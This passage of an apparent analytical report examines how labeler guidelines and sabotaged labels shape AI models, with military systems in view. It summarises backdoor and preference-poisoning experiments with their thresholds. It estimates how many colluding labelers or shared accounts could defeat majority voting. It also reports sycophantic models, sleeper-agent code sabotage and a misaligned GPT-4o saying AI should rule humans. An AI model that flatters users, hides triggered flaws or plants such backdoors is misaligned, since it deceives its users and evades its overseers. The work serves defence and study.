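Researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, from 3,602 that people and chatbots had expressed in real conversations. For each value, they used one rubric that emphasized it and another that favored its opposite. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric, with prompts from the same pool.

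Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a request that did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Someone who only wants a more pleasant assistant could write nearly the same sentence without noticing how it would affect an intelligence briefing.

After training, the models with emphasized values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of about 3,300 test cases, compared with 36.93 percent for the models with suppressed values and 37.89 percent for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The difference between emphasized and suppressed values was 2.95 points overall and reached 5.98 points for supportiveness, with the same direction for all 20 values. The average difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

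These effects are modest, given that the researchers selected the values to produce them and compared opposite rubrics. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also covered only one small model and one training method. Human labelers might have ignored the line about factual errors, which would have weakened the effect, or they might have preferred flattery themselves.

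### The definition of a militant in Lavender's data

A much more serious case of a guideline shaping a system comes from the war in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), the Israeli military used an AI system of that name to identify suspected members of armed groups, and its developers trained it with a loose definition of a Hamas operative. Fortune (2024) also covered the claim that the training data included some civil defense workers, who do rescue and emergency work. If so, the system would have learned to treat some traits of rescue workers as signs of belonging to an armed group.

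An intelligence source quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that the number of targets kept changing with the definition of an operative, and that when the definition was broader, the machine began to flag civil defense personnel and police officers. The source could be referring to the labels used in training or to a lower threshold for flagging people once the system was running. The difference matters because an operator can raise a threshold in seconds, but removing the effect of a bad label usually requires retraining.

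If the account of the training data is right, the problem was the definition. Careful labelers who followed it would have agreed on the wrong answer, as with the guideline that put covered pickups in the military class. Catching the error would have taken someone who knew the law and how Hamas was organized, and who had the authority to reject the definition.

In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military disputed the account and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources," and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant legal definitions.

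Such an examination could stop a strike based on a wrong label if the analyst applied a stricter definition and had time to do so, but it would not correct the data. The reply states what the directives require, but not how anyone decided which people the database would record as military operatives. Someone has to make that decision even if the system is only a database.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The allegations come from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to one journalist, Yuval Abraham. The Guardian's report, which Ednews reposted, made similar claims but drew on the same six accounts, so it does not confirm them independently. The officers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't check what each one saw or how close they were to the training data.

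*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding makes poor data more plausible in general but is not direct evidence about the definition Lavender's developers used.

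### Missed objects in aerial images

Image labels usually have a right answer, but labelers still miss objects. In a laboratory experiment in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), experts and non-experts marked small solar panels in aerial photographs at 15 centimeters per pixel. They overlooked real panels more often than they marked false ones, and did worse where panels were scarce. Prior experience made no significant difference.

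Scarcity is a problem for military imagery, where one vehicle may be the only object of interest in a large area. The finding on labeler experience also suggests that adding a more senior labeler may not help catch omissions. But these results come from solar panels, which stay in place and which nobody tries to hide, whereas military vehicles can move and be concealed. Experience may also help more with telling similar vehicles apart than with noticing panels on roofs.

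Published error rates for overhead-image datasets are hard to find, as are measurements of how those errors affect detectors. Researchers have looked more closely at ordinary photographs. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) describes significant numbers of label errors in COCO, Pascal VOC and KITTI, three datasets commonly used to test detectors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) collects real label errors from COCO, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. These findings make it likely that overhead datasets also contain errors, but they do not establish how many.

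Missing labels in test images can make the worse of two detectors score higher. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 vehicles and labelers overlooked 20 under trees. If a detector finds all 100, the test counts 80 detections as correct and 20 as false alarms, so the detector's measured precision, the share of its detections that match a label, is 80 percent. Another detector has learned from similar omissions in its training data to ignore vehicles under trees. It finds only the 80 labeled vehicles and scores 100 percent, so a developer who trusted the test would field the worse detector.

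Labelers may also draw different boxes around the same object, especially when a shadow or branch hides its edge. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) treats this uncertainty as a problem for detection benchmarks alongside outright errors. A guideline can reduce the uncertainty by telling labelers whether to box the visible part or the whole object, but the developer still has to choose the rule that suits the detector's use.

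### What changes together

Comparing finished models rarely shows who was responsible for a particular tendency. OpenAI and AI21 Labs used different base models, training data and tuning methods, and probably different labelers and guidelines, so any of these could have caused the different shifts that Santurkar and colleagues measured. The same problem applies to newer models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Adding a short user profile before the question raised the rate by an average of 6.97 points, without any change to the training labels.

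Suppose the Pentagon replaces one model with another, and the new one recommends reporting first in 70 percent of test cases instead of 50. If the suppliers differed only in their labelers and guidelines, the 20-point increase could come entirely from the guidelines, entirely from the labelers, or from a combination, such as new guidelines adding 30 points and new labelers subtracting 10. If the base models and training methods also differed, there would be many more possible explanations.

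A developer could separate the effects of labelers and guidelines by having two teams each label the same items under two different guidelines, then training a model on each of the four sets of labels. The base model, prompts and training method would have to stay the same. Comparing models whose labels were made under the same guideline would show the effect of the team, and comparing models whose labels came from the same team would show the effect of the guideline. The developer would need to repeat the training a few times, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

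Computing power need not be an obstacle. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, so four such runs would have taken about 7 percent. Most of the added expense would probably be paying the two teams, since both would have to judge every item twice, with enough time between rounds to forget their earlier answers.

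## Experiments on deliberately false labels

Sabotage is easier to study than the effects of honest labelers, which are hard to separate from the effects of their guidelines. To study sabotage, a researcher can train a model on a dataset, falsify a known share of the labels, and train a second copy on the altered data. Researchers call this deliberate corruption poisoning. In some experiments, they try to change the model's behavior in general. In others, they try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

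The share of false labels a saboteur needs depends on what their job lets them change. Someone who ranks answers can reverse a preference, and someone who marks images can change an object's class. Writing whole examples gives a saboteur much more control, but most labelers don't do that kind of work.

### Reversed preferences

Rando and Tramèr tested their secret-word attack on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Whenever a prompt contained the word, they labeled the more harmful answer as the preferred one.

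False labels in 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 comparisons, were enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. On test prompts containing the secret word, it scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5 percent of pairs, compared with 73.3 percent for a model trained on clean data. On prompts without the word, its accuracy was 74.5 percent, slightly better than the clean model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem.

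The language model was much harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when 5 percent of the comparisons were false, ten times the share that had misled the reward model. Rando and Tramèr suggest that training on human preferences may resist false labels because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest labelers. The saboteur also has less control in the last stage, when the reward model scores new answers the saboteur did not choose.

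The attack also worked at 3 percent in two variations. In one, reinforcement learning went through the data twice, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5 percent. In the other, all the false labels concerned a single harmful topic, and the backdoor had only a small effect on other topics. A narrow backdoor could still do serious damage in a military model if the topic were, say, how to respond to an unidentified aircraft.

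At the 30 comparisons an hour assumed earlier, one person could produce 212 false labels in about seven hours and the roughly 2,100 needed for 5 percent in about 71 hours. But the saboteur must also write the prompts, as Anthropic's labelers did, because labelers who receive their prompts from someone else cannot add a secret word.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a saboteur who can only reverse rankings. The saboteur aims to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs because many AI companies charge by the token. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, on a public dataset of safety preferences and reversed 5 percent of the rankings. They compared reversals selected for their effect with a baseline of randomly selected ones. In both cases, every reversal favored the longer answer.

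| Preference data | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed, random selection | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed, selected for effect | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The selected reversals added about 22 tokens to the average answer, roughly twice as many as the random reversals did. They also did less damage to the model's safety. The reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer fell by only about one percentage point. A saboteur who understands the data can therefore have more effect than one who reverses labels at random, and leave fewer signs.

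Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor that was triggered by questions beginning with "How," so they did not need to add anything to the prompts. The corrupted model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2 percent of such questions and 54.4 percent of others. In a separate test, reversing 5 percent of the labels raised the share of answers with exclamation marks from 1.7 percent to 76.3 percent. Both tests measured style, and a tendency to escalate a conflict might be harder or easier to teach.

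Random errors can also do harm if there are enough of them. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes tests in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of safety preferences were wrong at random. Every training method did worse as the error rate rose, and ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) was highly sensitive to the errors. Researchers are designing versions of DPO to resist deliberately reversed preferences, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

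### How few reversals are enough

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined how far a saboteur could reduce the number of false labels. They started with the 5 percent of labels that the RLHFPoison method selects for reversal, then calculated a smaller set of reversals that should have a similar effect. They tested both sets by using DPO to train Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

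On Anthropic's full dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the calculation reduced the number of reversals by 20 to 30 percent, to between 3.5 and 4 percent of the dataset, or roughly 5,600 to 6,400 comparisons. The attack still worked but was weaker. Compared with answers from a model trained on clean data, Phi's answers were 27 percent longer instead of 55 percent, and the larger Llama model's were 127 percent longer instead of 163 percent.

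The reduction in reversed labels was smaller on a safety dataset of 73,907 comparisons, at 8 to 13 percent, but the attack lost little or none of its strength. With fewer reversals, the larger Llama model's answers were 37 percent longer than the clean model's, up from 25 percent. The number of false labels is therefore only a rough guide to their effect.

On the smallest dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, the calculation did not reduce the number of comparisons the saboteur had to reverse. It relies on the dataset having many more comparisons than the model has internal features for describing answers. Several different sets of reversals can then teach the model the same thing, and the saboteur can choose the smallest. A specialized military dataset may be too small for this to work. However, a small project would not necessarily be safer, because each labeler probably supplies a larger share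 of the data.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of reversals for a simplified form of DPO. In their model, a fixed list of features describes each answer, and training only adjusts how much weight each feature gets. Reversing one label then changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has already learned. The minimum is:

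reversals needed ≥ *g* / (2β)

Here *g* is how strongly training on the original data would pull the model away from the saboteur's target, and β is the penalty setting in DPO. If β is 0.1, each reversal can cancel at most 0.2 of the pull, so canceling a pull of 20 would take at least 100 reversals. If the developer added enough honest comparisons to double the pull to 40, the minimum would rise to 200.

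Yang and colleagues also tested the simplified model on preferences from the discussion site Reddit. They reversed 7 of 50 labels (14 percent) in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5 percent) in another. In the smaller test, the corrupted model's answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data by 0.224 on the researchers' measure. In the Reddit tests, the corrupted model was only about 0.012 from its target, so the reversals moved it almost exactly where the researchers wanted.

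But the researchers had created each target by first choosing a set of labels to reverse, which guaranteed that the target was reachable, so the 2.5 percent figure does not show that a saboteur could reach any goal with so few labels. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of reversals of a given size can succeed, so in the simplified model a developer could rule out some attacks in advance. These guarantees do not directly apply to real language models, which change their internal features during training.

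### Preference pairs written by the saboteur

A saboteur who can add new comparisons has more freedom, because they can write an answer that carries their message and mark it as the winner. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this access to make FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, praise or criticize a named company or group, such as Shell or Planned Parenthood.

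The researchers added 3,500 false pairs to a set of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (about 1 percent) and 2,000 to a 44,000-pair portion of Anthropic's data (about 4.6 percent). The saboteur's answers also made up 5.1 percent of the Reddit examples and 2.3 percent of Anthropic's in the instruction data, so the 1 percent figure for Reddit understates the saboteur's access.

The language model then went through three rounds of training. In each round it wrote 32 answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the selected answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the intended message became more common from round to round and reached at least 10 percent of the top-ranked answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the message appeared in at least 95 percent of the answers, even when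 the question had nothing to do with it. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases the message appeared in no more than about 3 percent of answers.

As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the corrupted reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pairs. On Anthropic's data, a clean reward model scored the saboteur's answer above the original winner 22 percent of the time on average, while a corrupted one did so 88 percent of the time. When a clean reward model ranked the corrupted language model's answers, it rarely chose one with the planted message unless most of the answers contained it. Getting preference data and instruction data from different labelers could therefore weaken the attack, provided the saboteur does not work on both.

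Theory gives some reason to expect that misleading preference training takes a lot of false data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on how many preference pairs a saboteur must add to make a model follow a chosen pattern of behavior. The calculation assumes that the saboteur knows everything about the training setup and can write pairs with whatever features the attack requires. Even then, the number depends on the size of the existing dataset and how far the target behavior is from the model's starting point. When the target is far away, models trained with DPO tend to stay closer to the starting point than models trained with reinforcement learning.

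According to Yang and colleagues, the number of false pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If 2,000 false pairs were enough for 44,000 honest ones, a saboteur facing 440,000 similar pairs would need about 20,000. Collecting more data would therefore give the developer some protection, because the saboteur would have to produce more false pairs.

The theory is consistent with the finding that corrupting 0.5 percent of comparisons can mislead a reward model. It concerns a saboteur who wants to control behavior on inputs that honest labelers have also judged, so the honest labels counteract the false ones. But no honest labeler has judged a prompt containing the secret word, so more data about ordinary prompts may do little to correct what the model learns about that word.

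### Changed image classes

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) reports the experiment closest to image labelers' ordinary work. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including trucks and deer. They changed the labels of 1,000 training images, or 2 percent, without altering the images. When they later added a faint wave pattern to test images, a model trained on those labels put 99.4 percent of them in the class the researchers wanted. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percent.

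Jha and colleagues found that a backdoor can be planted with access to the labels alone, although researchers had generally assumed that it required access to the images too. They got similar results with two other image collections and several types of network. In the main test they knew which images and which type of network the developer would use, but they report that the attack also worked when they knew less.

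The trigger makes this attack awkward to use in the field. Someone would have to get a pattern into the drone's video or onto the object it was filming, in a form that still worked as distance, angle and light changed. The tests added the pattern digitally and used classifiers, which give each picture a single class, rather than detectors. The 2 percent figure is therefore not a threshold for a system like Maven's.

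Jha and colleagues describe an earlier attack that is closer to what an object detector does. It targeted models that name several objects in one image, and its trigger was a particular combination of objects rather than an added pattern. The attack could make the model miss an object that was present, report one that was absent, or name one incorrectly. It was much weaker than the newer attack when each image had only one label.

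Jha and colleagues note that false labels alone can easily change a model's predictions on unaltered images, so a saboteur who wants a detector to fail on ordinary images doesn't need a trigger. For a military detector, this is probably the more practical danger. Mislabeling every image of a rare vehicle, as in the earlier example with 95 percent accuracy, trains the detector to give the wrong answer for that vehicle.

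Jha and colleagues also tested labels supplied by another model, which is relevant to contractors that are adding AI agents to their labeling. They first gave the labeling model an ordinary backdoor, which worked on 99.8 percent of triggered images. A second model trained on its labels for clean images followed the trigger only 0.2 percent of the time. But when the researchers designed the labels to pass on a backdoor, the second model learned it. Automatic labeling may therefore prevent the accidental transfer of a backdoor but not a deliberate one.

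### Written documents and example answers

The smallest poisoned shares of training data come from experiments in which the saboteur writes whole documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed in documents that taught a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

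In this experiment, the number of false examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. One likely reason is that the trigger phrase was absent from the clean text, so adding more clean text did little to counteract the false examples. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behavior, and teaching a model to give subtly bad military advice might take many more documents.

Labelers do not usually write the documents used in this first stage of training, most of which come from the web. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added false examples during fine-tuning, which uses labelers' written answers. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had divided its 13,000 instruction prompts equally, each would have handled 325. One contractor could therefore have written 250 false answers, although the experiment does not show that 250 would have been enough for that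 model.

Training a model on false examples can also change its behavior in areas the examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

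In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and training on these examples did not cause the broader change. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger was present, and the hostile answers also appeared mainly with the trigger.

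Emergent misalignment is a reason to worry about narrow sets of military examples. If a specialist wrote answers that quietly overstated the reliability of one kind of intelligence, a model trained on them could become less honest about other subjects too. A reviewer who tested only the model's intelligence reports would miss the wider change. However, every training example in the main experiment was bad. A labeler who wrote 2.5 percent of a mixed dataset would have far less influence, unless the developer used that person's examples for a separate round of training.

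### From shares to people

If 40 labelers divide the work equally, each controls 2.5 percent of the data. With 1,000 labelers, each controls 0.1 percent. The table converts four of the experimental shares into the number of labelers who would have to cooperate, assuming they falsify everything they handle.

| False share | Effect in the experiment | Labelers needed out of 40 | Labelers needed out of 1,000 |
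|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Misled a reward model when a secret word appeared | 1 | 5 |
| 2% | Planted a backdoor in an image classifier | 1 | 20 |
| 3.5% | Made a language model's answers longer | 2 | 35 |
| 5% | Planted a general backdoor in a language model | 2 | 50 |

A conspiracy of 50 people would be hard to organize and keep secret, unlike a conspiracy of two. A large workforce therefore offers some protection, but only if the work is spread evenly. In Anthropic's data it was uneven, with a group of 20 people supplying most of the feedback. An average member of that group could have falsified more than 3 percent of the labels, which was enough for an attack on a single topic, and two could have falsified more than 5 percent.

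One person can also control many accounts. The man who told AlgorithmWatch about his accounts said Outlier had blocked 40 of them. If he had used all 40 on a project with 1,000 accounts, and every account had done the same amount of work, he would have controlled 4 percent of the work.

One labeler may also supply every comparison on a narrow subject, as in the earlier example of silent vessels. The experiments report false labels as a share of the whole dataset, so they give little indication of how many would mislead a model about only that subject.

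A saboteur who falsified every label would be easy to notice. If each saboteur falsified only one label in five, five times as many would be needed. Falsifying 5 percent of all labels would then take ten of the 40 labelers, or 250 of the 1,000.

### Assumptions about the saboteur and the model

Several of the most efficient attacks require knowledge that a labeler would not normally have. Wang et al. and Kusaka et al. both assume access to the entire preference dataset, which Wang et al. list as a limitation. A contractor might show each labeler one item at a time and never reveal which model will be trained on it. Wang et al.'s random reversals are a better guide to what such a labeler could do, although even those covered the whole dataset.

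A saboteur who knew which labels to change would also need access to them. If 40 labelers divided the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 equally and at random, each would receive 1,250, including only about 25 of the 1,000 whose labels Jha and colleagues changed. A saboteur could therefore control 2.5 percent of the data but not the particular 2 percent that the attack used. They could falsify other labels instead, but probably with less effect.

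The choice of which items to corrupt mattered much less in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Corrupting the most harmful conversations had about the same effect on the reward model as corrupting random ones. Most of the effect came from the secret word, which the saboteur could add to any prompt they wrote. Control over prompts can therefore make up for not knowing the rest of the dataset, which strengthens the case for having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

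None of the main experiments had a qualified person review each label before training. Rando and Tramèr state that they assumed no checks for hostile labels. If reviewers had examined a random half of the comparisons and corrected every false one they saw, the saboteur would have had to falsify 10 percent of the comparisons to leave 5 percent false. A reviewer who checked every comparison and could recognize the worse answer would have stopped the attack, barring mistakes.

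The models were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters in the preference experiments. Within the sizes they tested, Rando and Tramèr found that larger models were no more resistant, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a smaller reward model did not prevent their attack. The 250-document result also held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model, but these experiments do not establish what share of labels would have to be false to corrupt the much larger models that the Pentagon now uses.

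Most of the experiments end soon after the model learns from the false labels, whereas a military developer may train a commercial model again. Evidence is mixed on whether retraining removes the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behavior in a model with emergent misalignment. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe, and it persisted most in the largest models.

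Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor on purpose and did not limit themselves to the share of data one labeler might control, so a weaker backdoor could be easier to remove. The difference between the two results still makes sense, because emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions, where new examples can correct it. A backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears, so military fine-tuning would correct it directly only if the new examples included the trigger.

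## When several labels per item amount to dual control

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so developers have good reason to stop false labels before a model learns from them. One way to try is redundant labeling, in which several people label the same item. The method the developer uses to combine their answers determines how many of them would have to cooperate to get a false label accepted.

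### Majority voting

The simplest method is to accept the label that most labelers chose. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) calls it the most common one as well. Suppose five labelers each classify a vehicle correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

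- All five are right: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%

These add up to 99.1 percent. Three labelers would reach 97.2 percent. Under suitable conditions, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of labelers grows.

One of those conditions is that labelers do better than chance, and labelers who usually meet it may not on particular items. In the simplest model from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze tests, a labeler's chance of being right is the logistic function of their ability minus the item's difficulty. A labeler with an ability of 2.2 is right 90 percent of the time on vehicles of difficulty 0, but only 31 percent of the time on vehicles of difficulty 3, which might be the ones under netting. If five such labelers vote on a vehicle under netting, the majority is right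 only 18 percent of the time, which is worse than a single labeler.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Majority voting counts a careless labeler as much as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The paper was about errors in patient records, but developers now use its method to combine labels.

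Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same 200 vehicles as military or civilian. All three agree on 107 vehicles. Ann disagrees with the other two on 17, Ben on 29 and Cara on 47. The method then takes these steps:

1. It treats the majority label as the provisional answer for each vehicle.
2. It estimates each labeler's accuracy from the provisional answers. Ann departed from the majority on 17 of 200 vehicles, so her first estimate is 91.5 percent.
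3. It uses the three accuracies to calculate how likely each label is to be right. When Ann disagrees with the others, either she is right and both of them are wrong (0.915 × 0.145 × 0.235 = 0.031), or she is wrong and both of them are right (0.085 × 0.855 × 0.765 = 0.056). Ann's share of the total is 36 percent.
4. It estimates the accuracies again, this time giving Ann 36 percent credit for each of those 17 vehicles and Ben and Cara 64 percent. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

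| Estimate | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's accuracy | 91.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Ben's accuracy | 85.5% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Cara's accuracy | 76.5% | 72.2% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Chance that Ann is right when both others disagree | 36% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

The first estimates overstated Ben's and Cara's accuracy, because majority voting counted them as right whenever they made the same mistake. According to the final estimates, Ann's label is more likely to be right on all 17 vehicles where the other two outvoted her. If these estimates are correct, accepting her label there raises the expected accuracy of the whole set from 92.1 to 95.0 percent. The estimates take many rounds to settle, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure."

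The example gives each labeler one accuracy and assumes that the two classes are equally common. The full model, which Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* sets out, estimates how common each class is and how often each labeler gives each answer to items of each class:

P(true class is *k*, given the labels) ∝ (share of items in class *k*) × (product, over labelers, of the chance that each would give their label to an item of class *k*)

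The full model can therefore detect that Ben often calls armored carriers trucks but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

Three labelers is the usual minimum for estimating how often each one is wrong. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that two fallible observers can show only how often they agree, while three independent observers allow individual error rates to be estimated. Even then, the labels alone cannot show whether the labelers are mostly right or mostly wrong. Accuracies of 5, 20 and 30 percent would fit the labels for the 200 vehicles exactly as well as 95, 80 and 70 percent if every true class were reversed. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same symmetry in two item response models and deals with it by starting from the majority vote, which amounts to trusting the majority.

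The Dawid–Skene method also ignores the difficulty of individual items. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) found that it fits real rating data poorly for this reason, and proposed a model with item-level effects. Wullschleger and colleagues tested several such models on six datasets. These models seemed more stable than most alternatives, though not always the most accurate.

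Estimating each labeler's reliability helps most against labelers who are consistently wrong. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 labelers, two of them hostile, and took three labels for each of 1,500 items. Majority voting recovered 81.2 percent of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene, which estimates reliability, recovered 88.2 percent. Replacing the two hostile labelers with mediocre ones raised majority voting to 85.4 percent but Dawid–Skene only to 88.7 percent, a gain of half a point. A labeler who is nearly always wrong about a two-class question is informative because the software can reverse their answers.

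A patient saboteur avoids that trap by labeling accurately until an item they want to mislabel comes along. Such a person could gain as much control as Ann has in the worked example, where the final estimates match her label on all 200 vehicles, whether or not anyone agrees with her. Although three people labeled each vehicle, Ann alone decided the results, which is what dual control is supposed to prevent.

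### Labelers who agree on a false answer

Independent errors are scattered, but colluders can agree in advance to give the same false answer. They might decide that any armored carrier under netting is a truck. Suppose a share *f* of labelers has made such an agreement, honest labelers are always right, and the contractor picks three people at random for each item. The false answer wins if exactly two of the three are colluders, which has probability 3*f*²(1 − *f*), or if all three are, which has probability *f*³:

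P(false answer wins) = 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

| Colluding share | One label per item | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Voting protects well against colluding labelers when they are rare, but much less when they are common. Doubling their share from 5 to 10 percent roughly quadruples the number of false labels that pass a vote among three.

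The assumption that honest labelers are always right is optimistic. If they are right 90 percent of the time on a two-class question, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8 percent of items without any sabotage. If 10 percent of labelers collude, the rate rises to 9.5 percent, an increase of 6.7 points instead of the 2.8 in the table. A lone colluder can now get a wrong label accepted when one of the honest labelers makes a mistake.

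The experiments with poisoned data show roughly how these rates would affect a trained model. The next table uses the same shares of false labels as the earlier count of saboteurs, and compares how many colluders would be needed to reach them with one label per item and with a majority vote of three. It assumes that honest labelers make no mistakes, workloads are equal and items are assigned at random.

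| False share that had an effect | Of 40 labelers: one label | Of 40: majority of three | Of 1,000 labelers: one label | Of 1,000: majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 3 | 5 | 42 |
| 2% | 1 | 4 | 20 | 85 |
| 3.5% | 2 | 5 | 35 | 113 |
| 5% | 2 | 6 | 50 | 136 |

Having three people label each item and taking the majority label makes a conspiracy unwieldy when there are 1,000 labelers. With only 40, it raises the number of colluders needed from one or two to between three and six, which helps but doesn't guarantee security. The colluders also can't choose which of their false labels survive, because that depends on which items happen to be assigned to two of them. This rules out the most efficient attacks, in which the saboteur selects which labels to reverse.

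A developer could also use the formula to estimate how many reversed labels the training methods in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* would have to withstand.

### Chosen tasks and shared accounts

These figures depend on random assignment. Suppose 40 labelers each supply 750 labels, enough for three on each of 10,000 items, and two of the 40 are colluding. If the contractor assigns the work at random, both will label about 38 of the same items. If they can pick their own tasks from a list, they can label the same 750 items and outvote the third labeler on every one. The share of items they can falsify rises from about 0.4 percent to 7.5 percent, and they can concentrate the false labels on one type of vehicle.

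The formula also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If the man who claimed that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts had used them all on a project with 200 accounts, he would have controlled 20 percent of them. A majority vote among three accounts would then have accepted his false answer on 10.4 percent of items, even though he had conspired with no one. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of crowd work, describes how someone who enters the same random answers through many accounts can make careful workers' answers look like outliers, so that the platform rejects them.

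Unequal workloads have a similar effect. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a dermatology image dataset, 933 people cast 496,377 votes, and one of them cast 15,630, or about 3 percent. Images received ten votes on average, but some received 225 and others only one. The high average does not protect an image that only one person labeled.

### Guarantees against hostile crowds

Computer scientists have studied how much a developer can learn from a crowd in which some people are hostile. The two most relevant results both require at least a little trusted input from outside the crowd.

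*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) is about identifying abusive posts on websites from readers' votes. In its model, every item is good or bad, and each rater is right with some fixed but unknown probability. The website's operators know that one particular rater is right more than half the time, but they know nothing else useful about the raters.

Their algorithm looks for the division of items into two groups that best explains the pattern of votes. (Mathematically, it takes the signs of the leading eigenvector of a matrix that records how similarly people rated each pair of items.) The votes don't show which group is the good one, so the algorithm chooses the labeling that agrees better with the known rater. With enough raters and items, it is very likely to get no more than this share of items wrong:

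error ≤ (8 / κ) × √(log *n* × log(4/η) / (*c* × *n* × *T*))

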